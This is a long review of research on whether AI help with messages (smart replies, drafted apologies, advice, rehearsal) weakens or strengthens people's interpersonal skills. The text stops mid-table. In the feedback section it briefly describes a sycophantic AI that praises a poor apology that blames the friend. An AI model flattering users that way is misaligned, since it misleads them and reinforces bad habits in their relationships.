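# AI-mediated communication and interpersonal skill: what the evidence shows

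## AI in conversations between people and the skills at stake

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system modifies, suggests or writes messages on someone's behalf. Its uses range from the trivial, such as correcting the spelling in a note about a meeting, to matters on which friendships depend. Suppose a person has missed dinner with an old friend for the second time in a year, and the friend writes, "I waited an hour." The person owes an apology, and AI can be involved at four points.

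The messaging program may show smart replies under the friend's message, which are ready-made responses such as "So sorry!" or "Can I call you?" that the person can send with one tap. The person can instead send an AI-drafted message, asking a chatbot to write the whole apology and sending it under their own name. In what researchers call AI-guided communication, the person asks the chatbot what the friend is probably upset about, and whether to explain the missed dinner or simply own up to it, and then replies in their own words. The person can also use the chatbot for rehearsal, practising the conversation aloud or in writing with a simulated partner, an AI character that plays the friend.

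### Where the terms come from

The field's founding definition comes from Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, although Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, had already used the term for experiments on Airbnb hosts' profiles. The 2020 definition requires a computational agent to work on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that person's communicative or interpersonal goals. Gmail's smart replies were the standard example at the time. The suggestions tended to be cheerful, and users could pick one, edit it or ignore them all.

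Hancock and colleagues sorted such systems by medium, the goal they optimise for, whether they serve the sender or the receiver, magnitude, and autonomy. The last two matter most for the apology. Magnitude is how much the AI changes, from fixing a typo to writing an entire message. Autonomy is how far the system acts without supervision. A drafted apology is high in magnitude but can be low in autonomy, since the person still reads it and decides whether to send it. With large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, AI typically contributes more of the message than before. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes the step from short suggestions to longer messages that fit the conversation under way. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) names apologies and condolences as emotional work that people are tempted to hand over because AI can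 write with so much apparent empathy.

Hancock and colleagues' definition excludes conversations with agents that represent no other person, such as Siri or Alexa, so it also excludes rehearsal with a simulated friend. Advice is a borderline case because the friend may never receive any of the AI's wording. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) treat advice as a separate practice with three features: the person and the AI both take an active part, the AI contributes strategy rather than wording, and the person decides when to consult it and what to do with the answer. Their example is deciding whether to apologise or stand by one's opinion after an argument. The 26 users they interviewed tended to combine these uses, first having the AI analyse the problem and then asking it for strategies or rehearsing the upcoming interaction.

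Whether AI supplies the words or only helps a person prepare affects what researchers can study. A friend who receives a smart reply or an AI-written draft is reading a machine's words, so researchers can study what the friend thinks of them. When someone uses AI for advice or rehearsal, the friend receives only what that person says, and the interesting question is how the person has changed.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) list conflict advice, role play and drafted replies among the social uses of chatbots. They argue that developers who train systems on users' immediate satisfaction will miss slower effects on the users' relationships. They say these effects could be good or bad. Practice may give people confidence for the real conversation, while persistent offloading (handing a mental or social task to a tool instead of doing it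 oneself) may weaken the skills that relationships need. The paper bases its argument on other people's research, so it gives reasons to look for such effects but does not measure them.

### The parts of interpersonal skill

Interpersonal skill is the ability, shown in behaviour, to understand other people, respond to them and settle matters with them. No single test covers it. Studies measure at least four parts separately, and a person can be good at one and poor at another.

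The apology begins with working out how the friend feels. "I waited an hour" could mean the friend is angry, hurt or out of patience. Psychologists often test this ability with tasks that have a right answer. *(State) empathy* describes several, including the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at a picture of a pair of eyes and choose which of four emotional states it shows.

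Expressing care differs from sensing what someone feels. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people text support to an AI partner with a problem such as a lost job, then scored the messages on six behaviours. Inviting the other person to say more, affirming their feelings and showing understanding tend to make people feel heard, while giving unrequested advice, turning the conversation to oneself and playing down the other person's feelings tend to do the opposite. Before any coaching, scores ran from −11 to 12, nearly the whole possible range, and how empathic people believed they were had no relation to the skill they showed. Many participants reported feeling for the partner but did not put it into words.

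An apology most directly tests a person's skill at handling conflict. Much research on this skill relies on the Interpersonal Competence Questionnaire, developed by the psychologist Buhrmester and colleagues, which covers five areas: starting relationships, voicing displeasure, sharing personal information, giving emotional support and managing conflict. *Exploring the relationships among interpersonal competence, perceived stress and cognitive reappraisal* used the Chinese short form, which includes an item that could apply to the missed dinner. The item concerns being able to admit that you might be wrong when a disagreement starts to build into a serious fight.

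The remaining skill is the willingness to start a difficult conversation and stay in it. It is easy to overlook because a person who never starts the conversation leaves nothing to score. The friend needed this skill too. *Interpersonal Determinants of Suicide Risk Among Young Adults* quotes items from another short form, including one about confronting a close companion who has broken a promise, which is roughly what saying "I waited an hour" does.

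The questionnaire does not cleanly separate willingness from ability, because people rate their competence and comfort on one scale. The wording in *How Emotional Intelligence Influences Students' Life Satisfaction During University Lockdown* combines "I'm poor at this" with feeling very uncomfortable in a single answer. A low score may come from someone who apologises clumsily or from someone who could apologise well but dreads it. Rehearsal could therefore raise a person's score by calming their nerves, even if their skill did not improve.

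### Message quality, confidence and contact

Three other quantities often stand in for skill, and each can move without it.

AI can improve a message without improving the sender's skill. Kumar and colleagues note that raters who do not know the source often judge replies by language models to be more empathic than replies by people. A person who sends an apology drafted by a model may therefore send a better apology than any they have written, without getting better at apologising.

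Confidence is also a poor guide to skill. *Measures of empathy and compassion* cites a meta-analysis of 85 studies with 14,327 participants, in which people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy (their grasp of what others feel) accounted for about 1% of the variation in behavioural tests of it, a correlation of about 0.1. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* reports a correlation of −0.06 between a questionnaire and a task for the same ability, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI help may widen the gap between confidence and skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews experiments on logical reasoning in which ChatGPT raised people's scores, but they overestimated how well they had done.

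The weak correlations between tasks and questionnaires could mean that the two measure different things, so they don't establish that only tasks measure the real skill. In French schools in low-income areas, *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted students' outcomes better than a behavioural task did, and that the best predictor was a questionnaire teachers filled in about their students. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that a task captures a person's best effort on one occasion, whereas a questionnaire captures what the person usually does, which surely matters more for social skill. The success of the teachers' questionnaire suggests asking people who deal with someone regularly, rather than relying on a laboratory score or the person's own opinion.

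The amount of social contact, the last of the stand-ins, is different from interpersonal skill. Someone might answer twice as many friends because answering takes one tap, without treating any of them better, while a person who sees few people might treat them very well. Denton and colleagues list social withdrawal and the loss of interpersonal skill as separate risks.

### Performance with help and learning that lasts

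Even a good measure of behaviour can mislead if researchers take it at the wrong time. Psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, which fluctuates. Learning is a relatively permanent change that lasts through periods of disuse and carries over to new situations (transfer).

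Learning can occur without showing in performance. In a classic 1930 experiment, which Soderstrom and Bjork retell, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end each day and steadily made fewer errors. Another group found no food until day 11 and seemed to make little progress before then, but once the food appeared, its errors dropped at once to about the level of the first group. Those rats had been learning the maze all along. Performance can also improve without much lasting learning. Cramming practice into one stretch usually improves results on the day, but people usually retain more when they spread it out, as the British postal service found when it had its workers learn to type postcodes. The conditions that produce the most errors in training are often those that teach the most. Learners seldom notice this and tend to mistake smooth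 practice for progress.

An AI system adds a further complication because it can produce part of the performance itself. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation, reviewed research on generative AI in education and reports several studies in which students with general-purpose chatbots handed in better work than their peers. The advantage disappeared in exams without the chatbot, and sometimes became a disadvantage. Tools designed for teaching tended to do better. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that prescribes what to do from AI that directs a person's attention. The drafted apology looks like the first kind and good advice might be the second, but this evidence comes from schoolwork, programming and puzzles. Only social experiments can settle whether it holds for apologies.

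### Four requirements of a direct test

A direct test of whether AI use erodes or builds people's interpersonal skill needs random assignment, repeated AI use and, after a delay, an assessment of how participants interact with real people without AI. These requirements provide a standard for judging research on all four uses.

Random assignment comes first because people choose when to ask an AI. Many of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said they turned to it when they had run out of other ideas, and those who found it most helpful tended to use it less over time. A survey of such people could easily find that heavy users handle conflict badly, even if the AI had taught all of them something. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine,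 the share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is consistent with deskilling, but the AI wasn't randomly assigned, so a change in patients or workload could have caused some or all of it.

Random assignment also provides a comparison group that works without AI, which is needed to show that AI use improves a skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested an assistant that gave people feedback on how they were using its help. On a later test without AI, these participants did about as well as those who had never had AI help. The design may therefore have prevented a loss of skill, but it did not produce a gain. Such trials are feasible, at least for mental tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of them, with tests after the AI help ended.

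The use has to be repeated because both the hopes and the fears are about habits. Someone who has AI draft one apology misses one chance to practise, which is unlikely to have a lasting effect. Long use may also affect some parts of a skill and not others. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. By analogy, a person who relied on AI for years might still word an apology well but no longer recognise when one is due, and a test of wording alone would not detect that loss.

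An unaided test measures what someone can do after the AI has been removed, and for interpersonal skill it should involve real people. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* that training should be judged by long-term performance and by transfer to related tasks and altered contexts. Moving from a simulated partner to a real friend alters the context considerably, because the friend remembers the first missed dinner, may not answer for two days and can refuse the apology. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 91% of participants found the simulated partners' troubles quite or very realistic, which is encouraging but does not establish that their practice would carry over to a person with a grievance against them.

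Testing people after a delay helps researchers avoid mistaking a passing effect for learning, since someone who has just finished a coached rehearsal has the coach's phrases fresh in mind. There is no set rule for how long to wait. One of the older memory experiments in Soderstrom and Bjork's review tested people up to 28 days later, and several weeks does not seem too long for a skill that people may need only a few times a year.

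For the missed dinner, researchers would randomly assign people to have AI draft their awkward messages, to rehearse with it, or to manage without it, and continue this for months. They would then withdraw the AI, wait some weeks, and have each participant settle a real grievance with someone who did not know which group the participant had been in. Such a study would be slow and expensive. A study that meets only some of these requirements can still answer a narrower question, as long as nobody overstates the answer. Better performance with a simulated partner shows improvement only in simulation, and a friend's good opinion of a drafted apology is evidence only about the draft.

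## Theories of how AI help could weaken or strengthen social skill

Researchers and philosophers have proposed several ways AI help could change how people deal with one another. It could deprive them of practice, or of occasions to find out what they feel. It could teach them, as a good coach would, or change what they expect of other people without changing their abilities. These effects can all occur in the same person at once, but the theories predict different results, so a well-designed trial could distinguish them. Economists also theorize that a message that takes no effort to write gives its recipient only weak evidence that the sender cares.

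### Lost practice

The simplest worry is that people lose social skills they stop practising. A person learns to apologise by apologising, often badly, and seeing how the other person reacts. If a chatbot writes the apologies, the person gets less practice and should do worse when the chatbot is unavailable.

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) make this argument about mental work in general. Learners may never acquire a skill if AI does their practice for them. For example, school students who let an AI solve their practice problems later did worse on a test than classmates who had never had AI. Experts may also lose existing skill when AI does the work. As evidence of this decline, the paper cites the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, though that study's before-and-after design doesn't rule out other explanations.

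Cash and colleagues expect the damage from offloading to be limited. A skill, in their terms, is a learned behaviour for a particular task, such as doing arithmetic or flying a plane. Basic cognitive abilities are general capacities that all skills rely on, such as working memory and selective attention. Research on cognitive training has generally found that practice improves people's scores on the trained task and little else. They take this as a sign that basic abilities are hard to change, and so may not decline much with disuse either. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would be different, since schooling does seem to be associated with modest changes in basic abilities.

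The distinction between skills and basic abilities applies fairly well to friendship, which Cash and colleagues don't discuss. Knowing how to word an apology, or when to stop explaining, looks like a skill. The attention it takes to follow what a hurt friend is saying looks more like a basic ability. If so, the theory predicts that people whose chatbot drafts their apologies will become worse at composing apologies unaided, but no worse at comforting someone in person, which they still do themselves. The loss should grow with how much they hand over, and should be greatest for teenagers, who are still learning. If people became worse at tasks they had never given to the AI, that would need another explanation.

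The theory also assumes that the person would otherwise have practised. Someone who used to ignore a friend's complaints loses no practice by sending an AI-drafted reply, and may gain some if the friend then calls. The assumption seems more likely to hold for comforting people. *Go Cry to Gpt* (Shastry and Gray, 2026) reports four preregistered studies in which seeing AI as capable of empathy made people more willing to leave comforting others to ChatGPT and reduced the time they spent doing it themselves. These results support the early steps of the argument, but they concern willingness and effort, and skill might not decline as a result.

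Philosophers use the term "moral deskilling" for the version of this worry that concerns character. They compare it to the effect of industrial machinery, which devalued machinists' craft knowledge while creating demand for new skills. Technologies that come between people could likewise give them fewer chances to practise moral skills, though they could also create chances to learn them. On this view, losing moral skills matters more than losing craft skills because people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and a good character.

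### Lost self-discovery

People who let AI write their apologies could lose some self-understanding, even if they keep all their social skills. Ten-Herng Lai of the University of Stirling and Alfred Archer of Tilburg University argue that people find out what matters to them partly by working out how to say what they feel. Their philosophy paper, which StudyFinds' *AI Flirting Tools On Dating Apps Can Weaken Emotional Skills* (2026) summarises, covers apologies, break-up texts and flirtation. It draws on the philosopher Talbot Brewer's view that emotions reveal what people judge to matter before they reflect on it. In Lai and Archer's example, Eileen thinks of herself as unambitious, then gets a promotion and feels proud. If she tries to make sense of the pride, she may discover that recognition at work matters to her more than she had thought. They argue that someone who habitually skips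 that effort over a lifetime ends up understanding themselves poorly.

How much a person loses depends on which parts of the task they leave to AI. Lai and Archer's "complete outsourcers" send the AI's text without asking whether it matches their feelings, so a break-up message might thank the partner for their time together when the sender mostly regrets it. "First drafters" edit the AI's version and remove emotions they don't feel. But they still skip the harder step of putting their feelings into words, and a polished draft may lead them to feel what it describes. "Reflective engagers", who use AI to ask better questions about their own feelings, fare best. Lai and Archer are mainly concerned about people who turn to AI several times a day.

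Their support comes from examples and from earlier research on thinking, not feeling. In one study they cite, participants wrote opinion pieces with an AI model designed to favour one side. Their writing tended to favour that side too, and few realised the model was biased. An AI draft could plausibly have a similar effect on someone's account of why a relationship ended, although feelings about someone they have lived with may be harder to shift than an opinion.

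Self-knowledge matters to interpersonal skill because people who don't know what they are sorry for can only apologise in general terms. To test the theory, researchers could ask people who had recently quarrelled with someone to write about it alone, edit an AI draft, or answer an AI's questions. Some weeks later, they would ask everyone what had upset them. If the theory is right, the people who edited a draft should give vaguer accounts and use more of the AI's phrases. Vagueness is only a rough measure, since researchers can't know exactly what another person felt. Unlike the effect of lost practice, this one should appear even in people who already apologise well.

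### Learning from examples, feedback and repetition

AI help could strengthen social skill by giving people feedback on their messages that they rarely get in ordinary life. A friend who gets a clumsy apology rarely explains what was wrong with it, so the person who wrote it can make the same mistake for years. A chatbot can comment on an attempt and offer a better version for comparison. It can also play the friend, so the person can practice as often as they like without risking the friendship.

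AI help can build skill in these ways only if the person makes some of the effort. To learn from an example, they have to notice how it differs from what they would have written and apply that difference next time. Cash and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people who use an AI's output as an example to emulate, or who use it for feedback, can do better later without it. In the school study, an AI tutor that probed students' knowledge and withheld the answers protected them from a loss but did not put them ahead of classmates without AI.

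The feedback also has to be accurate. A sycophantic AI system, which affirms the user's views and actions whether or not they deserve it, might praise an apology that blames the friend. Each rehearsal would then strengthen a bad habit. A simulated friend who forgives too easily would have a similar effect.

If the theory is right, people should improve on an unaided test. To test this separately from lost practice, researchers could give two groups the same chatbot and require one group to write its own message before seeing the AI's. The learning theory predicts that the people who write first will overtake a group with no AI, while lost practice predicts that the people who start from the AI's draft will fall behind the group with no AI, and both predictions could be true.

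### Changed expectations of other people

Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, list four possible harms that they want researchers to investigate. People's social skills may weaken from lack of practice ("use it or lose it"). People may also socialise less, because a chatbot offers some of the benefits of a relationship without the effort of keeping a friend. They may value other people less, for instance because humans seem less competent by comparison. And the habit of treating chatbots coldly, or even abusively, could carry over into how they treat people.

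If chatbot use lowered people's regard for others, it would harm their relationships even if their social ability stayed the same. A chatbot answers at once and requires nothing in return. Someone used to that may come to see a friend's complaint about a missed dinner as unreasonable and not apologize, even though they could write a good apology. A laboratory task in which participants try their best would miss this change, but the person's friends would probably notice it. This theory therefore predicts that friends' ratings of the person will fall while task scores hold steady.

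Researchers could also show chatbot users and a comparison group the same slow, slightly clumsy reply from a person and ask them to rate the sender as a friend. They would have to assign chatbot use at random to learn whether it caused any difference in the ratings. Chatbot users might rate the sender lower, but they might also rate the sender higher, because people who get instant sympathy from a machine may think more of a friend who gives up an evening for them.

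### Effort as a signal of care

Recipients often take the effort behind a message as evidence that the sender cares, and *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* reports that handing such a task to AI makes people seem to care less. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 signalling theory explains how effort can show this. An action reveals a person's quality if it is less of a burden for people who have that quality, so that only they find it worthwhile.

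These invented numbers illustrate the theory. Suppose a sender gains 10 if the recipient believes that they care. The burden of writing a thoughtful message is 4 for a caring sender, who already knows what bothered the recipient and wants to put it right. It is 15 for an indifferent sender, who would have to work this out and would resent the time. The caring sender gains 10 − 4 = 6 overall by writing, while the indifferent sender would lose 5 and so stays silent. Only caring people write, so the recipient can be certain that the sender cares.

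Now suppose AI cuts the cost to 1 for everyone. An indifferent sender can gain 10 − 1 = 9 by sending a message that looks just as thoughtful. If 60 of every 100 potential senders care, the recipient's confidence depends on how many of the other 40 use AI:

| Indifferent senders who use AI | Messages from caring senders | Messages from indifferent senders | Confidence that the sender cares |
|---|---|---|---|
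| None | 60 | 0 | 60/60 = 100% |
| Half | 60 | 20 | 60/80 = 75% |
| All | 60 | 40 | 60/100 = 60% |

In the bottom row, confidence equals the share of caring people among all senders, so the message tells the recipient nothing about whether its sender cares. Indifferent people would still write despite recipients' doubts. If the gain falls in proportion to confidence, from 10 to 6, an AI-drafted message still brings 6 − 1 = 5. A caring person who writes unaided gets only 6 − 4 = 2, but could get 5 by using AI. Caring people then have a reason to stop practising, so a loss of trust can lead to a loss of skill.

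A message can show that the sender cares because writing it takes more effort for an indifferent sender than for an attentive one. AI could make writing easier without removing that difference. If a good AI apology needed details that only an attentive friend remembers, it might still take an indifferent sender more effort than they thought it was worth, and the apology would remain good evidence of care. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill similarly argues that generative AI can make job applicants look more alike or reveal their skill more clearly, depending on conditions.

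### Evidence from job applications

Hiring offers field evidence on the signalling prediction, because writing a letter for a specific job takes more effort than sending a generic one. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs, from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to grade how closely workers' proposals engaged with the job, and click records to estimate how long each proposal took.

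Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers spent about a minute and a half on the average proposal, and a given worker tailored proposals better when they spent longer on them. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, an increase in tailoring of one standard deviation (a measure of how much proposals vary) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, the equivalent cut had fallen to about $15.

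Tailoring also stopped predicting good work. Among workers hired before ChatGPT, those with better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert found no such relationship in the later period. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. Over the same years, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have read each proposal less closely. That alone would not explain why tailoring no longer predicted good ratings.

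Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures estimate the effect of losing the signal completely, not a change observed in actual hiring.

Individual applicants can benefit even as the signal loses value. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the AI tool on the same platform led to better-tailored letters and more callbacks, and weaker writers' letters improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found the largest improvements among weaker applicants, but no increase in interview invitations, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants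 were using language models placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Friends might similarly come to place more value on a phone call, or on a message that a chatbot could not have written.

### How far hiring resembles friendship

Employers on Freelancer.com know little about most applicants. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, and that over 99.9% of the applications in the study came from workers who had never worked for that employer. Friends, by contrast, have years of evidence about each other. If a recipient is already 95% sure that the sender cares, an uninformative message doesn't change that, and the friendship loses little. By this reasoning, AI drafting should do the most damage in early dating, between new acquaintances,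 and after a breach such as a second missed dinner, when the friend has begun to doubt that the sender cares.

Employers and friends also want different things. An employer wants working code and uses the proposal only to judge whether the worker will deliver it. Battisti (2025) argues in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* that an apology matters in itself. In his example, Jamie ends a quarrel with a partner, Kia, by sending messages written by ChatGPT that perfectly match Jamie's intentions.

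Battisti considers three explanations of what is wrong with this and finds none of them sufficient. Secrecy can't be the whole problem, because Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had been open about using ChatGPT. Lack of effort can't be either, because some people settle quarrels well with very little effort and nobody blames them. Lack of commitment doesn't explain it, because an insecure partner might turn to ChatGPT because the relationship matters so much to them.

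Battisti's own explanation is that some duties in a relationship require a particular person to carry them out. A partner who has agreed to mow the lawn can hire a gardener, but a partner who ought to console someone after her sister's death can't send a psychologist instead, however skilled. Battisti thinks the same is true of apologies. Jamie has to do the thinking and feeling that produce the apology, and the apology has to fit the person Kia knows.

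On Battisti's view, AI drafting would take something from Kia even if she were certain that Jamie cared. The signalling model cannot represent this loss. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If effort matters only as evidence, Jamie can supply other evidence, perhaps by being considerate for the next six months, whereas on Battisti's view Jamie would still owe Kia an apology.

### Greeting cards and advice from friends

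People saved effort in their relationships long before chatbots existed. Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, notes in ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) that people already use pre-written birthday cards and put poems in love notes. He thinks something about the effortlessness of AI puts people off, because they want effort as a sign of investment in the relationship.

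The signalling example suggests why a printed birthday card is more acceptable than an AI draft. The sender still has to remember the birthday, choose the card and post it. The recipient can also see that the verse is printed, and gives the sender credit for remembering rather than for the rhymes. An AI draft removes more of the effort and can pass for the sender's own work. The difference is one of degree, though, and depends on custom. If everyone assumed that AI had helped with every message, recipients might treat an AI draft much as they treat a card.

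The effort someone puts into a message is an imperfect sign of how much they care. A caring person who has dyslexia or is writing in a second language may find a thoughtful message so hard to write that they send nothing, and the recipient may take the silence for indifference. AI could prevent this misunderstanding by helping them write the message. Claessens accepts that dyslexia or the lack of a shared language could justify using AI in personal messages.

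Advice from friends is a harder comparison, because it is as hidden as a chatbot's help and hardly anyone objects to it. Battisti notes that a chatbot might even be preferable if Kia would rather Jamie did not discuss their quarrels with friends. He replies that a friend can ask Socratic questions to help Jamie understand the quarrel and explore their own feelings, because the apology is still Jamie's to make, but that a friend who dictated it word for word would raise the same objection as ChatGPT.

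By that standard, AI-guided communication can be as innocent as asking a friend. One practical difference is that friends tire of hearing about the same quarrel and may eventually tell Jamie to just call Kia. A chatbot is available for every message of every day, and Lai and Archer worry about people using it that often.

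## Experiments on live conversations with AI suggestions

In a conversation, people respond to each other's messages, so AI suggestions shown to one person can change what both write. Researchers study this by pairing strangers in a chat program, randomly choosing who sees suggestions, and afterwards asking each person about the other.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed experiments of this kind. It is a revision of a 2021 preprint with the same title by Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues. The experiments tested the smart replies of that time, which were a few words long and came from Google's Reply model.

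### Smart replies between strangers

The first experiment put 438 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, into 219 pairs. Each pair had to agree on the top three changes the site could make to deal with unfairly rejected work, a subject most of them had reason to care about. The researchers decided separately for each person whether smart replies would appear, so both people had them in some pairs, only one did in others, and neither did in the rest. Participants didn't know whether their partner had smart replies or which messages were smart replies. The average conversation lasted just under seven minutes and had 21 messages.

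Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages, close to the 12% the paper gives for Gmail in 2017. People with access to them sent about 10% more messages per minute. Afterwards, participants rated how cooperative their partner had been and how accurately words such as "kindhearted" and "shy" described that partner. The researchers combined the word ratings into scores for dominance and affiliation (roughly, warmth).

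Using smart replies raised the ratings people received from their partners for cooperation and affiliation, but did not change their ratings for dominance. Having access to smart replies made no detectable difference to how cooperative or warm people found their partners. The suggestions therefore benefited the person who sent them, even though the partner rating that person did not know which messages contained them.

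### Estimating the effect of use from access

The researchers could randomise access to smart replies but not their use. Comparing heavy users with light users would have been misleading, because someone who often taps "Sounds good!" may simply be more agreeable. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method from economics that relies only on the differences in use caused by randomised access.

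Suppose, as an invented example, that people rate partners without access to smart replies 5.0 on average and partners with access 5.3. Partners with access use smart replies for 15% of their messages, and those without use none. Because access was assigned at random, it caused the 0.3-point difference in ratings. If access affects ratings only through the smart replies that partners send, a 15-percentage-point rise in use produced that difference. Dividing 0.3 by 0.15 gives 2.0, the predicted gain in ratings when a partner goes from sending no smart replies to sending only smart replies.

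The division assumes that the effect grows in a straight line from light use of smart replies to total use. The estimate for affiliation was 21.79. Under the scoring formula printed in the preprint, affiliation can only range from about −14.5 to 14.5, so a partner who sent only smart replies would gain three quarters of the scale. A gain that large is hard to believe, and the experiment provides no evidence for it, because the researchers excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked smart replies instead of holding a meaningful conversation.

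It is more sensible to interpret the estimate near the rate of use that occurred. If one message in seven uses an AI suggestion, the estimate implies a gain in affiliation of about 3 points, or a tenth of the scale. The 95% confidence interval, based on the reported statistics, is roughly 1 to 5 points, so the gain could be tiny or fairly large.

### Suggestions that people see but do not send

The calculation also requires the assumption, which economists call the exclusion restriction, that access matters only through the smart replies people send. Hohenstein and colleagues consider this plausible because participants did not know about their partners' access. That keeps people from rating a partner lower for having AI, but the suggestions can still influence the partner who sees them. Someone who reads the suggestion "I like it" may not send it but still type something friendlier than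 they would have otherwise.

If 0.1 of the 0.3-point difference in the invented example came from this kind of friendlier typing, only 0.2 would be due to smart replies that partners sent. The correct answer would then be 0.2 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.3, so the method would have overstated the effect by half.

The evidence is mixed on whether seeing smart replies changed what people typed themselves. In the first experiment, people with access to smart replies wrote more positively, by 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers left out the smart replies, the difference was 0.019 and no longer statistically significant. They conclude that seeing suggestions did not affect what people typed. But 0.019 is nearly three quarters of 0.026, so the data are also compatible with a small effect. The second experiment supports the researchers' conclusion better, because hardly any difference in tone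 remained between the groups when they removed the smart replies.

If merely seeing suggestions does matter, the finding that partners with access made a better impression still holds, because it depends only on the random assignment. But it becomes uncertain how much of the effect came from the messages they tapped. A partner who taps replies may also seem warmer because the words are cheerful or because the answers come faster, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

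### Actual and suspected use

Participants also rated how often they thought their partner had used smart replies, from "never" to "always". Here the pattern reversed, and the more use they suspected, the less cooperative, less warm and more dominant they found their partner. This held after the researchers controlled for the partner's actual use.

Both patterns can be true because people were poor at telling who used smart replies. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion. A partner who tapped "That's great!" at the right moment could seem friendly, and a partner who typed every word could be suspected of using smart replies if their answers were curt and slightly off the point.

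The suspicion result is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned access but not suspicion. Curt answers like the second partner's could make someone both dislike a partner and suspect AI, without the suspicion having any effect of its own. Dislike might even lead to the suspicion. Participants answered the questions after the conversation, and someone who had just spent seven minutes with an unhelpful stranger might conclude that the stranger was using AI.

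Hohenstein and colleagues argue that when people use smart replies openly, AI's bad reputation cancels the benefits. Their data fit that claim but don't test it, because nobody used smart replies openly. A test would have to randomly vary what people believe about their partner's use of AI. Other experiments do this by labeling messages, in order to study the disclosure penalty, which is the drop in a sender's ratings once others learn that AI was involved.

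### The tone of the suggestions

In their second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of people discuss a policy issue with Google's smart replies, with only positive suggestions such as "I can't agree more", with only negative suggestions such as "No you are not", or with no suggestions. The program picked the positive and negative suggestions at random from a list, so they often had little to do with what the other person had just written. The sample was 299 pairs in the preprint and 291 in the published version.

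Negative suggestions made conversations about a third of a standard deviation more negative than positive suggestions did, and the difference between negative suggestions and Google's was nearly as large. The preprint grouped Google's suggestions with the positive ones and reported that both made conversations more positive than having no suggestions. The published paper is more cautious about Google's smart replies, reporting that conversations with them were not significantly more positive than conversations without suggestions. The experiment therefore shows that the tone of suggestions can affect the tone of a conversation, but it doesn't show that Google's smart replies made people more cheerful.

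Better evidence for a shift towards positive language comes from a small laboratory experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues (2021). According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email*, one person in each of 35 pairs of strangers had to explain by text message how to put ten complicated shapes in order. In half the pairs, that person had to use Google's smart replies, and their language was more positive than that of people who typed everything. In his talk *My AI must have been broken*, Naaman counts the result as confirmation of a "positivity shift". Because the researchers required the smart replies, some of the shift is just the positive wording of the replies themselves. Outside a laboratory, people can ignore a cheerful suggestion that doesn't suit the occasion.

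In the first of the two larger experiments, when one person used more smart replies, their partner's own typed messages also became more positive. If one message in seven is a smart reply, the implied change is only about 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1, but it affected someone who may have had no AI at all. In an interview for Dolan's *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (2023), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, Malte Jung, one of the researchers, concluded that whoever controls the suggestions has some control over how people deal with one another.

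### Blame when a conversation fails

AI suggestions may also change whom people hold responsible for a bad conversation. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had 113 students each chat with someone presented as another participant who actually worked for the researchers. After five minutes of small talk, the two had to agree on which five of nine people should get places in a lifeboat. The partner followed one of two scripts, either agreeing readily or answering with lines such as "That is wrong" and "I don't get it" until time ran out. Half the students used WhatsApp, and half used Allo, a now-discontinued Google messaging app that offered smart replies.

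Students then divided 100% of the responsibility for the outcome, and those using Allo could assign some of it to the AI. The table shows the averages for the 98 conversations in the main analysis, with the AI's share calculated as the remainder.

| Outcome and app | Self | Partner | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
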